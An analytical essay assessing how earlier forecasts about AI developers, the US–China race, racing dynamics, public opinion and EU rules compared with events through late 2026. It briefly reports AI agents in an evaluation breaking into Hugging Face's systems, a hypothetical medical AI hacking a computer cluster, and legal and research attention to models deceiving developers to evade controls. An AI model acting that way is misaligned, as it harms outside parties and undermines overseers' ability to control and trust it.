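The surveys can be checked against ten developers of leading models in late 2026, five American and five Chinese. Choosing the ten required some judgement, especially for the Chinese companies, whose ranking changes often.

| Developer in 2026 | Position in the 2020 survey | Reason, if absent |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Listed, among the four largest | |
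| Google | Listed through DeepMind, among the four largest | |
| Meta | Listed through CommAI, a Facebook research project | |
| Anthropic | Absent | Began in 2021 |
| xAI | Absent | Began in 2023 |
| DeepSeek | Absent | Began in 2023 |
| Moonshot AI | Absent | Began in 2023 |
| Alibaba | Considered and left out | No sign of AGI work |
| Zhipu AI | Absent | Existed from 2019 |
| Xiaomi | Absent | Existed, but mainly as a phone maker |

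Three of the ten were on the survey's list, four did not exist yet, and the other three existed but were left out. Zhipu, which grew out of research at Tsinghua University in Beijing, is the clearest omission. Fitzgerald and colleagues had searched mainly in English and warned that their count was a lower bound. Xiaomi is hardly an omission, because it had no comparable programme in 2020.

Only three of the 72 projects, about 4%, belonged to organisations that were among these ten leaders six years later. Size was a much better guide to which projects would lead, since two of the four largest were OpenAI and DeepMind. The other two, the Human Brain Project and Blue Brain, were trying to simulate brains. The Human Brain Project ended in 2023 without producing anything like AGI.

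Even the three successes need some qualification. Meta's language models did not grow out of CommAI. Google was on the list because of DeepMind. The list left out Google Brain because that group focused "on narrow AI", although its researchers had introduced the transformer, the network design behind GPT-2 and its successors. Google merged the two groups in 2023.

Google Brain was missing from the survey because Fitzgerald and colleagues excluded projects that worked only on deep learning unless they explicitly said they were trying to build AGI. They knew that some people expected deep learning to lead to AGI, but so many groups used it that including them all would have made a project-by-project survey unmanageable. The exclusion was reasonable, but it selected projects by their stated goals rather than their ability to train very large networks, which proved decisive. A list of the organisations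 with the most AI chips would probably have been shorter and more useful.

The newcomers were less surprising than they look in the table. Anthropic's founders had worked at OpenAI, and Elon Musk, who started xAI, had co-founded OpenAI. The surveys therefore included some of the right people, but not the companies they would later start. DeepSeek is harder to connect with the list. It grew out of High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that had already bought thousands of advanced chips for its own research.

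### Why scaling favoured a few companies

In 2019 a group with about $50,000 could train a copy of GPT-2. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2024* estimates that the computation used for training cost $78 million for GPT-4 and $191 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. The cost of training a leading model rose more than 1,500-fold in the four years between GPT-2 and GPT-4. The premise that a small team would need only modest computing resources failed for building the best model, though it still held for copying an older one.

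A developer also needed thousands of chips in one place, engineers who could keep them working together, and an investor willing to fund the work before there was anything to sell. Large cloud companies, which rent out computing power, had the chips and the money. In 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit arm, and Microsoft invested $1 billion and became OpenAI's cloud supplier. Amazon and Google later invested in Anthropic and supplied it with computing power.

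Fitzgerald and colleagues had noticed parts of this pattern. They recorded that OpenAI had become partly commercial, was affiliated with Microsoft, and had earlier received donated cloud services from Amazon. They also thought it notable that Amazon, Apple and Alibaba had no visible AGI projects despite their resources. Amazon did not need its own project, because it could become indispensable by supplying and financing another company's.

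In 2017 Baum had identified the more important economic condition, which was whether long-term AGI research would bring companies short-term profits. He thought that policy would be much more difficult if it did. In 2020 he and his colleagues found hints of this. Only three of the 45 corporate projects explicitly gave profit as a goal, but others were clearly hoping to sell something. After ChatGPT the condition was met, since each improved model was both a research result and a product, and revenue from one helped pay for the next.

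Universities could not keep up with companies. According to the *AI Index Report 2023*, companies produced 32 significant machine-learning models in 2022 and universities produced three. Academics still contributed methods, tests and criticism, and they trained the people whom the companies hired. But the open academic community that had been expected to lead AI development did not do so, and university review boards lost most of their importance as a way of controlling the strongest systems.

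DeepMind, one of the established leaders, is still at the front as part of Google, so Dafoe's scenario of a leading laboratory near a breakthrough remains plausible. But the scenario doesn't account for several laboratories approaching each advance at about the same time, as they now do.

### China as a fast follower

Lee was right that China would become the main rival of the United States, but his argument that China's data gave it an advantage did not hold for language models. Records of taxi rides and meals help predict what customers will buy, but language models learn mostly from text. Anyone can collect much of that text from the public internet, and a great deal of it is in English. Computing power was the scarce resource, and from October 2022 the United States tried to preserve its advantage in it by restricting sales of advanced chips to China.

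Ding's assessment has held up better because it treated factors such as data and hardware separately. His index showed that China's lead in data did not make up for its weakness in hardware, and readers could revise the forecast if one factor became more important. CSET's *The Question of Comparative Advantage in Artificial Intelligence* uses a similar division into hardware, data and algorithms. CSET also suspected that the high valuations of Chinese AI start-ups reflected a bubble. The best-known of those companies sold face recognition, and few of them became leaders in language models.

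Still, China did not fall far behind. *Smart Money on Chinese Advances in AI* (2019), a report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, predicted that China would keep making progress and advised Americans against a zero-sum mentality. That modest prediction held, and in January 2025 DeepSeek published R1, an open-weight model that came close to OpenAI's o1 on several mathematics and programming tests, four months after OpenAI first showed o1.

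DeepSeek also reported that the final training run of V3, the model underlying R1, cost about $5.6 million. The figure excludes earlier experiments, salaries and the purchase of the chips, so it cannot be compared with OpenAI's total spending, although many people took it as proof that capital no longer mattered. It does suggest that a skilled follower can reach a known result much more cheaply than the company that got there first.

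Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, reported in a January 2026 data insight that since 2023 Chinese models had taken seven months on average to match the best American ones, with a range of four to fourteen months. Such measurements could be biased in either direction. American companies sometimes hold back their best models, which would make the real gap longer, while published test scores are weak evidence of which country's businesses make better use of their models.

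A seven-month lag matters to customers who need the best model, since new ones appear every few weeks, but it gives little time to regulators, who may need years to pass a law. It also means that a dangerous ability confined to two or three American companies may soon be available in a model anyone can download, since Chinese developers have published the weights of many of their strongest models. Whether they should is disputed, but any plan that relies on controlling only the leading companies has to allow for it.

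The surveys had been more reassuring. In 2020 China led five projects and was a partner in four others, and the United States was involved in six of those nine. Fitzgerald and colleagues saw more cooperation than competition in these figures, and both surveys argued that the concentration of projects in the United States and allied countries would make policy easier. That concentration persisted among the very best models, but the cooperation did not last. Five of the ten leaders in the audit were based in China, so an agreement among the United States and its allies would now leave out half of them.

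### A model of the race

Researchers feared that rivalry would make the leading developers careless, whoever they turned out to be. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) built a small mathematical model of this risk in *Racing to the Precipice*. Dafoe cited the model in his agenda, and it gave Fitzgerald and colleagues a reason to count projects.

Each of *n* teams has a capability, a random number between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely. Each team chooses a safety level *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

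If one team has a capability of 1.5 and a safety level of 0.9, its score is 0.6. A weaker rival with a capability of 1.2 can choose a safety level of 0.5, score 0.7 and win. The world then faces a 50% chance of disaster, even though the more capable team had taken nearly every precaution.

A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team receives 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The number µ is the importance of ability relative to risk-taking, so when µ is high, a team gains relatively little by cutting precautions.

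Armstrong and colleagues then looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team would gain by departing alone. The calculation is simplest if no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount *d*, its chance of winning rises by *d*/µ. Winning instead of a rival is worth *se* to the team, so the expected gain is *sed*/µ. On the other hand, the team would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in that case it has just made its own AI more dangerous, at a cost of *d*/*n*. Setting the gain equal to the cost gives

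*s* = µ/(*en*),

up to the maximum of 1.

When µ = 2 and *e* = 1, two teams each choose *s* = 1, and there is no risk. Five teams each choose *s* = 2/5, and the probability of disaster is 60%. Each of the five has only a one-in-five chance of winning, so it worries less about the danger of its own AI, but it benefits as much from reducing safety as it would with two teams.

The other cases need longer calculations. Their formulas, again with µ = 2, give these probabilities of disaster:

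| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Knowledge of capabilities makes the race more dangerous because teams can tell when to take risks. A team that knows it is weak cuts its precautions to have any chance of winning. If everyone's capability is public, the strongest team can take only as many precautions as its lead over the runner-up allows, which is almost none in a close contest. Armstrong and colleagues found that complete ignorance was never more dangerous than teams knowing only their own capability or knowing everyone's. Which of those two was safer depended on enmity and on µ.

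More teams usually mean more danger, but they can reduce it when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. With µ = 5 and enmity of 0.5, the risk is 3% for two teams and about 1.3% for five. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and the winner is less likely to be weak when there are more teams.

The total number of projects is a poor measure of danger. Putting the survey's 72 projects into the model, with µ = 2, full enmity and no information, would give a 97% probability of disaster. Counting only the four large projects would give 50%. The difference comes entirely from whether a hobby project on GitHub counts as a competitor. Fitzgerald and colleagues recognized part of the problem, which is that the model draws every team's capability from the same range, whereas the largest projects in their survey had over 100 times the staff of the smallest.

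### Racing without a finish line

The model ends when one team builds the first AI. No such ending had occurred by late 2026. Rival companies released new AI models every few weeks, and a company in second place could still earn billions and try again.

In the model, a team that pauses may lose everything, but a company that postpones a product loses some weeks of sales and perhaps some customers. OpenAI delayed Astra for safety reasons in the summer of 2026 and shelved its successor in September, while Anthropic and Google were close behind or ahead. If the contest had been a single race between hostile teams that knew each other's strength, the model would have predicted very little caution from any of them. Either the companies are less hostile than those teams, or they do not believe that the next release will decide the contest.

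Readers of the model raised related objections in *AI arms race*, an online discussion. One suggested adding a government regulator. Another objection was that a team may need some safety just to make its system effective, in which case precautions would not simply count against its score. This is true of faults that customers notice, such as an agent deleting their files, but less true of harm to other people. For example, agents in an evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which was neither running nor buying the evaluation, and customer dissatisfaction would not have prevented the attack.

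The central trade-off therefore still applies to precautions that take time and mainly protect outsiders. A company will be tempted to cut these when its rivals are close, even if nobody wins for good. The risk also accumulates with each release. If each of twelve releases in a year carried an independent 1% risk of a serious accident, the chance of at least one accident would be about 11%. If accidents stay small, companies can learn from them between releases, which a single race does not allow.

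The result about information is more awkward to apply to a market. Companies publish test scores to attract customers, so each knows roughly how capable the others are, which is the most dangerous of the model's three cases at full enmity. Taken literally, the model implies that companies should keep their capabilities secret. But Armstrong and colleagues admitted that secrecy makes it harder to build trust and reach agreements, and it would also keep outside examiners from checking a laboratory's safety. Knowing that a rival takes precautions may reassure a company in a way that knowing the rival's capability does not, but the model does not represent that kind of knowledge.

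"Racing to the Precipice" (2013) recommended merging teams and reducing hostility between them. Mostly the opposite happened. People left OpenAI to found Anthropic, and Musk started a company to compete with OpenAI. Google's merger of its two laboratories did remove a team, though competition with OpenAI seems a likelier reason for it than concern about a race. Automated research could still create a finish line by allowing one company to pull away from the rest, and the paper's assumptions would then fit much better than they do now.

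### States as customers and gatekeepers

By late 2026, no government was known to have built a leading language model or taken over a company that had. The expectation that a state or military programme would lead development had so far proved wrong, at least in its strong form. Fitzgerald and colleagues concluded in 2020 that governments would mainly regulate private developers rather than drive development themselves, and that conclusion held up well.

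One reason is that investors were already willing to fund AI, whereas the American government paid for the atomic bomb because no company would have. In July 2025, the US Department of Defense announced contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI worth up to $200 million each. Microsoft had invested five times that maximum in OpenAI in 2019, when the company was far smaller. The military was one customer among many, and could buy access to the technology without developing it.

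States were more important as gatekeepers than as developers. American restrictions on chip sales limited what Chinese developers could train, and other governments began to consider regulating training compute. Britain's AI Security Institute tested new models before their release. The US government also gained some control over finished models through its June 2026 order on foreign access and its part in Anthropic's reviews of applicants for sensitive security tools.

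This is considerably more control than the surveys suggested, and it supports a weaker version of what Bostrom and Shulman feared. A government can exert control without owning a laboratory by deciding who receives the chips and who may use the finished model. That control does not extend to Chinese models that people have already downloaded.

The stronger expectation has also found new supporters. In November 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the American government would have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He argued that no state would leave a technology of such military importance to a start-up once it understood what the technology could do. The order of June 2026 is some evidence that officials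 had begun to think this way. But they chose to restrict a private company's product, which costs much less than building one, and they have little reason to do more as long as restrictions appear to work.

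## Was the public as slow to notice as researchers expected?

Many people who wrote about AI risk before 2023 expected the public and governments to ignore the danger until it was too late to do much about it. The American order of June 2026 restricting foreign access to AI models would have surprised them.

That expectation combines several claims. People can know about a technology without worrying about it. They can also worry about it but vote on other issues, so that it has little political salience, or weight in elections and politicians' decisions. Even a salient issue may lead to speeches and summits but no binding rules for developers. By late 2026, public awareness and concern had grown much faster than these researchers expected, but salience was still low and binding rules in the United States were patchy.

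### Why nobody would sound the alarm

The best-known argument for expecting inattention is in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Yudkowsky described a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Latané and Darley, in which groups of three students filled in a questionnaire while smoke entered the room. Five of the eight groups did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough. Students reacted 75% of the time when alone, but only 10% of the time when they sat with two actors feigning indifference.

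Yudkowsky thought the students were afraid of looking foolish. Each tried to seem calm, saw that the others seemed calm, and stayed put. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, and he couldn't remember one that had signaled a real fire. An alarm works because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody is embarrassed to leave. He predicted that no event would serve as a fire alarm for AGI, because people could always argue about what each new sign meant.

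He did not expect experts to settle the matter either. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, three years before he oversaw the first one. If even the inventors could not foresee these advances, people who knew less about the work had little chance.

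Yudkowsky once asked a panel of eminent AI researchers for the least impressive feat they were very confident AI could not achieve within two years. One of them named Winograd schemas, which are common-sense questions about pronouns, and predicted that no system would get 80 or 90% of them right. When Yudkowsky published his essay in October 2017, about a year of the two remained. The panellist was right but gave very little warning, because a language model passed 90% about a year after the two years ended.

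MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) quoted the choice Yudkowsky gave his readers: "You can either act despite that, or not act." He thought that people who waited for a signal would typically do nothing until it was essentially all over.

Yudkowsky's argument is narrower than people often assume. He denied that there would ever be a time when everyone could call AGI imminent without embarrassment. He did not say that the public would never worry about AI, and he allowed that the signs might become blatant "very soon before the end". That concession makes his argument hard to refute, since he could treat any alarm that did sound as evidence that the end was near.

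Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher, made a more concrete prediction about the public in 2022, in a scenario of the coming decades. In the scenario, somebody uses an AI model to create a virus that kills about a thousand people, and in a separate incident a medical AI hacks a large cluster of computers. People are concerned each time, but forget as quickly as they forgot the oil spills of the 2010s. Stefan Schubert, a researcher, commented that this was implausible. He argued that everyone understands oil spills, whereas harm from a new and poorly understood technology would make people worry about what it might do next.

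Low expectations of the public also affected what researchers thought was worth attempting. Three weeks after ChatGPT's release, Grace (2022) wrote in *Let's think about slowing down AI* that people who feared extinction from AI had historically "dismissed and ignored" the idea of deliberately slowing its progress. They had given her many reasons, including that careful developers would lose the race to reckless ones and that it was practically impossible to convince even AI professors of the danger, let alone a large part of humanity.

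Grace thought that people who had spent a decade and a half trying to design a perfectly good superhuman machine were applying a double standard when they considered a campaign for restraint too ambitious. She pointed out that societies had often held back valuable technologies, including human cloning and nuclear energy, usually without a world government.

### What Americans thought in 2018

Unlike some in the field, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe expected the public to gain influence over AI policy, as it had over immigration and climate change. They therefore surveyed American opinion for the Center for the Governance of AI in June 2018, and published the results in January 2019, a month before GPT-2 was released. The polling firm YouGov interviewed 2,387 people and matched them to a sample of 2,000 that reflected the country's make-up, according to Campus Technology's *Who Do We Trust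 to Develop and Manage AI?* (2019).

Each respondent read a short definition of AI and five examples drawn at random from a list of 14, which included translation and diagnosing disease. Afterwards, 41% supported developing AI further and 22% opposed it. Support was higher among college graduates (57%) than among people with a high school education or less (29%).

Zhang and Dafoe also asked Americans whether robots and AI require careful management, a question taken from a European survey. In the United States, 82% agreed and 6% disagreed, while average agreement in the European Union had been 88% the year before. Most people in both places wanted some control over AI before language models became well known.

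However, respondents could agree with that statement without accepting any particular rule or its drawbacks, and few people would want any powerful technology to be managed carelessly. Another question in the survey, which had them rate the likelihood and impact of 15 global risks over the next ten years, is a better measure of how much they cared. Zhang and Dafoe report in the Center for the Governance of AI's *General attitudes toward AI* that people rated harm from AI among the less likely and less serious risks, well below natural disasters and cyber attacks.

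Respondents did expect AI to advance quickly. The median respondent gave a 54% chance that by 2028 machines would do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median human. Machine-learning researchers were far more cautious in the 2017 survey that Yudkowsky cited. They collectively put the 50% mark 44 years away, or 121 years away when the question was about automating every occupation. The definitions differed, and some members of the public may have just chosen the middle of the scale. Even so, many people evidently believed that AGI might be near without experts telling them so, but they didn't think it was among the world's most urgent problems.

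### Concern rose once, and quickly

Awareness was low before 2018. The Center for the Governance of AI cites 2017 polls in which nearly half of Americans said they were unfamiliar with AI and only 9% of the British public had heard of machine learning. Most respondents to Zhang and Dafoe's survey did not realise that Google Search and Google Translate used AI.

By 2026, chatbots were no longer obscure. About half of American adults used them, up from roughly a third two years earlier, according to *Pew: Young Americans grow more wary of AI as job fears rise* (Tynes, 2026). In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), 70% described themselves as somewhat or extremely knowledgeable about AI. People may overrate their own knowledge, and these questions differ from the earlier ones.

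Pew Research Center (2026), a polling organisation in Washington, has better data on public concern over time. It has asked Americans six times how they feel about the increased use of AI in daily life.

| Survey | More concerned than excited | Equally concerned and excited | More excited than concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| July–August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
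| August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

The 2021 question also explained what AI programs do, so that first row is slightly less comparable with the rest.

Almost all of the increase came between December 2022 and summer 2023. The December survey began 12 days after ChatGPT's release, when many people had not yet tried it. By the next survey, they had also heard about GPT-4 and several months of public warnings, so the increase could reflect the technology, the warnings or both.

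National concern then stayed level for three years, although AI systems improved enormously. Perhaps everyone inclined to worry about AI was already worried by 2023. A chatbot in the news may also alarm people more than an agent that quietly does a programmer's work. In either case, concern may not rise as the systems become more dangerous.

Adults under 30 are an exception. The proportion who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 31% in 2021 to 47% in 2025 and 55% in 2026, and Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) links this concern to jobs. In that survey, 73% of them expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years, up from 61% two years earlier.

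In a separate Gallup series, 27% of American workers in August 2026 worried that technology would soon make their jobs obsolete, up from 13% in 2017, according to dpa-AFX's *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs To Technology*. Among college graduates, the figure rose from 8% in 2021 to 20% in 2023 and 25% in 2026. Unlike Pew's measure of general concern, Gallup's measure has recently started to rise again, by seven points in a year.

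The premise that the public would not notice AI was wrong, but the public mostly noticed a different danger from the one that worried Yudkowsky. Existential risk came last among people's concerns about AI in every demographic group in a 2025 poll cited in Transformer's spring 2026 article *The AI safety movement needs normies*.

### The events of 2023

Prominent people reacted to language models as fast as the public did. On 22 March 2023, eight days after GPT-4 was released, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter that asked all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Its signatories included Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of deep learning. No leading laboratory agreed to the pause. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that called for treating the risk of extinction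 from AI as a global priority, like pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it.

Governments followed in the autumn. On 30 October President Biden issued an executive order requiring developers of the largest models to report their training runs and safety tests to the government. Two days later, Britain opened a summit at Bletchley Park, where the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration about the risks of the most advanced AI. The British and American governments also announced institutes to test new models.

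These events came close to the alarm that Yudkowsky had ruled out, at least in their social effect. A scientist who talked about extinction in 2017 might have seemed eccentric, but after May 2023 could point to a list of famous people who shared the concern, including the people building the systems. Even Grace's neglected idea of slowing down became the subject of a widely discussed letter within about three months of her essay.

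But the signatories did not agree that AGI was imminent, and the sentence they signed gave no date. According to Yudkowsky, leading scientists had said they would believe AGI was imminent when an AI impressed them in conversation. One later reader of his essay reported that ChatGPT seemed pretty smart in conversation, and asked whether it was already an AGI. People still disagree about that, which is the kind of disagreement Yudkowsky had predicted.

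### Barnett's "inattentive humanity"

In November 2023 Matthew Barnett, a researcher at Epoch AI, argued that stories about AI risk had long assumed an "inattentive humanity" that would do little about the danger unless a few well-informed people intervened. He thought the events of that year had refuted this assumption, especially since they happened while AI was still fairly harmless and had hardly affected the economy.

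He traced the mistake to an idea of how AI would develop. In a 2011 debate, Yudkowsky had described "a brain in a box in a basement", a system that a small team builds out of sight and that improves itself within weeks or hours. The public could not react to such a system because it would not see it. If AI instead improves over several years while millions of people use it, they have time to find its faults and demand rules, as they have done with other technologies.

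Barnett concluded that advocates should worry less about whether regulation would come and more about whether it would be good, and that they should concentrate on problems nobody else was likely to solve. He thought some things could still go wrong, and mentioned the gradual drift of AI systems' values as a problem that governments might neglect.

He also made a checkable forecast, giving a 60 to 90% probability that before 2035 the United States would adopt safety rules with sensible requirements for detecting deception in the most powerful models. Such rules might require developers to test a model in a realistic simulation, or to question several copies of it and compare the answers. The range is wide and people could disagree about what counts as sensible, but few writers on AI policy in 2023 gave a date and a probability at all.

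Several readers replied that the policies of 2023 had taken years of work by people concerned about extreme risks, and one thought the lesson was to double those efforts. Barnett pointed to the timing in response, since governments had acted soon after the advances in language models and advocates had made no special push just before.

Another reader suggested looking at places where such advocates had little influence. China had adopted rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes by the end of 2022, and the European Commission had proposed its AI Act in 2021, so governments evidently regulate AI even without warnings about extinction. But the same reader thought parts of Biden's order showed the advocates' influence.

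The two explanations are compatible. Advocates had made similar arguments for years without much response, so the new models were probably necessary for the political reaction. But the models could not determine what the reaction would contain, and officials in a hurry tend to use existing proposals.

Many in the field felt they had too few proposals ready. In *Why was the AI Alignment community so unprepared for this moment?* (2023), an online discussion, a long-time reader asked why nobody had spent the previous decade preparing media training, political contacts and simple explanations. Dan H, who replied, had foreseen the change. In 2022 he moved much of his time from technical research to public writing, partly because he expected Google to see language models as a threat to its search engine. He also held back a finished paper until the release of GPT-4 so that more people would read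 it.

Other participants defended the neglect of media planning, arguing that the community had been tiny and that any plan would have become outdated every couple of years. One admitted to being surprised by how suddenly things changed, and would have wanted more "huge asks" ready in advance had they expected it. Another rejected the premise of the question because newspapers had been largely sympathetic and the British government was now paying for safety research.

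The fire-alarm argument may have contributed to the lack of preparation. Anyone who believed that no signal would come had little reason to plan for the months after one. Yudkowsky's advice to act early was sound, but many people took it to mean technical research, so they had fewer proposed laws and public arguments to offer when politicians asked.

### The retreat of 2024 and 2025

Barnett's view soon looked too optimistic. Leicht (December 2024) judged in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* that the political opening after ChatGPT had been too small for what advocates tried to do. California's governor had vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of the largest models, and the campaign had left a well-organised opposition. Biden's order was in danger because its supporters had failed to protect it from party politics.

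Leicht thought that advocates had tried to regulate dangers that did not exist yet. Such rules impose costs on companies immediately, while the benefits are invisible if all goes well. Warning about these dangers can also damage advocates' credibility. Some officials left early briefings very worried about AI-designed pathogens, and trusted the advocates less when later evidence suggested that current models posed a limited risk. Leicht would have concentrated on government institutes that could build expertise, and saved the political fights until the harm was easier to see. He acknowledged that this approach would be much less attractive if dangerous AI arrived suddenly, without smaller accidents first.

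On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, President Trump revoked Biden's order, the most substantial American measure of 2023, less than fifteen months after it was issued. The expectation that the federal government would not impose binding rules on developers returned.

The British and American AI safety institutes lasted longer, as Leicht had hoped, though both dropped "safety" from their names in 2025. The British one became the AI Security Institute, which was still testing leading models in 2026, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Apparently, a government can keep technical staff whose findings it values even when it dislikes the policy that created their jobs.

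Leicht was less accurate about California. He expected SB 1047's opponents to be more effective next time, but in September 2025 the same governor signed a milder law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. Since January 2026 it has required the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. New York passed a comparable law, the RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027. The European Union's AI Act also placed duties on developers of general-purpose models, including American ones.

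Barnett's forecast has eight years left to come true, and California's law brings it a little closer. Developers must report, among other incidents, a model deceiving them to get around their controls in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. But this duty is of limited use if the deception succeeds, and the law does not require the tests Barnett had in mind.

### Renewed alarm, and a voluntary accord

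In 2023, some researchers feared that the early warnings would look silly within five years and make people harder to persuade later. That has not happened so far. Pew found as much public concern in 2026 as in 2023, and the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 made the warnings more convincing.

The attack also tested Hobbhahn's prediction that people would quickly forget such incidents. Two months later, in September, Axios reported that Senator Josh Hawley had opened an investigation into the breach. The same month, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called on the industry to slow the pace of development, and Sam Altman of OpenAI publicly agreed. The Associated Press reported that both men then spoke to the United Nations Security Council about the risks. Schubert's view that a new technology would hold people's attention has fared better than the comparison with oil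 spills, though a few months of interest from politicians is a weaker test than whether ordinary people remember the attack in several years.

The federal response to this alarm was mostly voluntary. On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors. It has no legal force, and Trump vowed the same day never to "stifle" AI. The June 2026 order had shown that his government could restrict a model, but his government had not used that power to impose general safety rules, even after industry executives asked for a slower pace.

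Neither forecast matched the outcome well. Yudkowsky expected embarrassment to keep people from saying the danger was close, but by September 2026 the heads of leading companies were saying something similar in public. Barnett expected attention to lead to substantial regulation, but at the federal level it had mainly led to promises.

### A worried public with other priorities

Politicians can get by with promises partly because few Americans rank AI among the country's main problems. Gallup regularly asks people to name the most important problem in their own words, and its July 2026 results, based on 1,200 adults, have no category for AI (Gallup, 2026). The nearest category, "Advancement of computers/technology", reached 1% in April and rounded to zero in every other month from January to July. Some people who fear that AI will take their jobs may have answered "unemployment" instead,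 but only 1% gave that answer in July.

Gallup finished the July interviews three days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, so these results cannot show whether the later alarm had any effect. In October, voters' top priorities for the congressional elections were the economy, healthcare and the war in Iran, according to *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026). Half of registered voters called the economy extremely important to their vote. Climate change came last of 11 topics with 29%, according to UA.News' *Gallup names top concerns of US voters ahead of elections*. Scientists and campaigners have been warning about the climate for decades, so its low ranking is a discouraging precedent for AI.

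Economic worries had grown further by mid-November, after the elections. The share of Americans who named the cost of living as the top problem rose from 11% in July to 20%, according to a report in Ukrainian, UA.News' *Задоволеність ситуацією у США впала до 18%*. The researchers who expected little political pressure from ordinary voters have therefore been right so far.

Hostility to AI is nevertheless common. Transformer cites an NBC News poll in which voters viewed AI more negatively, on balance, than ICE, the American immigration enforcement agency. Yet a march in San Francisco against the AI race in March 2026 drew a couple of hundred people at most. Meanwhile, Leading the Future, a network of political funds backed by AI executives and investors, claimed to have raised $140 million. Politicians have more to fear from a well-funded group with a single aim than from a mild worry shared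 by half the country.

Advocates disagree about how to turn that worry into influence. Alex McCoy of Humans First, a campaign group, wants them to ally with people who are angry about jobs, surveillance and data centres. Leicht fears that a popular movement would drop the extreme risks from its demands and damage the credibility of the experts who warn about them. Yudkowsky and his colleagues had long treated public persuasion as a distraction, but he later turned to it. In February 2026 he and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, met Senator Bernie Sanders to discuss AI.

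In the surveys, far more people worry about jobs than about extinction. This supports McCoy's choice of issues. It also gives some grounds for Leicht's fear, because a law that protected workers or limited data centres could satisfy most worried voters without requiring tests for deception.

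## What happened to rules written for single-purpose AI?

The European Commission, which drafts the European Union's laws, proposed the AI Act in April 2021 to protect job applicants, borrowers and suspects from faulty AI. The Act was still under discussion when ChatGPT was released nineteen months later. Commission officials had assumed, like many policy researchers of the time, that an AI system has an intended purpose, so regulators could grade its risk by its use. Software that screens job applicants would need strict rules, while a spam filter would need hardly any.

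Rules that grade AI systems by their use assumed that each system has a single purpose. Language models do not, so the assumption failed for the most important systems of the following years. Several people had pointed out this problem before ChatGPT. Grading by use still makes sense for many ordinary harms.

### Why the Commission graded AI by use

In 2021 most AI products did one job. The same face-recognition method could unlock a phone or pick a suspect out of a crowd, and only the second use called for much supervision. A law that regulated methods would have treated both uses the same and needed revision whenever the methods changed.

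The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021) based its high-risk class on an AI system's intended purpose, "in line with existing product safety legislation". Under that legislation, the maker of a lift or a medical device states what the product is for, shows that it is safe for that purpose, and attaches the CE mark before selling it.

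They also drew on several years of expert advice. In 2018 the Commission appointed a High-Level Expert Group of 52 people, whose April 2019 ethics guidelines called for human oversight, sound data, transparency and technical robustness. More than 350 organisations tried out the guidelines, and the Commission turned many of them into legal requirements for high-risk systems. The idea of grading systems by risk came from other sources. Germany's Data Ethics Commission recommended five levels of risk in 2019, and the European Commission's White Paper of February 2020 proposed strict rules only where both the sector and the use were risky. Most respondents to a public consultation supported a risk-based approach.

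The Commission also considered imposing requirements on every AI system, including chatbots and spam filters, but chose the narrower option to keep costs down. Officials had in mind high-risk systems that would cost about €170,000 on average, and estimated that meeting the requirements would add €6,000 to €7,000. The computation for training GPT-4 cost several hundred times as much as one of those systems.

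### A hiring tool and a chatbot under the 2021 text

Suppose a software company sells a program that ranks job applications. The proposal defined the program's intended purpose as whatever use the company described in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. This program's purpose was recruitment, which was on the Commission's list of high-risk uses, so it would have counted as high-risk.

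The company, as the "provider", would have had to examine its training data for bias, document how the program worked, and design it to keep logs and allow a person to overrule it. It would also have had to test the program for this purpose, certify its own compliance and register the program in a public database. The bank, as the "user", would have had to follow the instructions, watch for problems and report serious incidents.

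Each duty fell on a party that could perform it. The company had the data to check whether women ranked lower than men with the same qualifications. The company assessed itself, which was the weak point, but the European Commission (2021) proposed fines of up to €30 million or 6% of worldwide turnover for breaking the rules on data.

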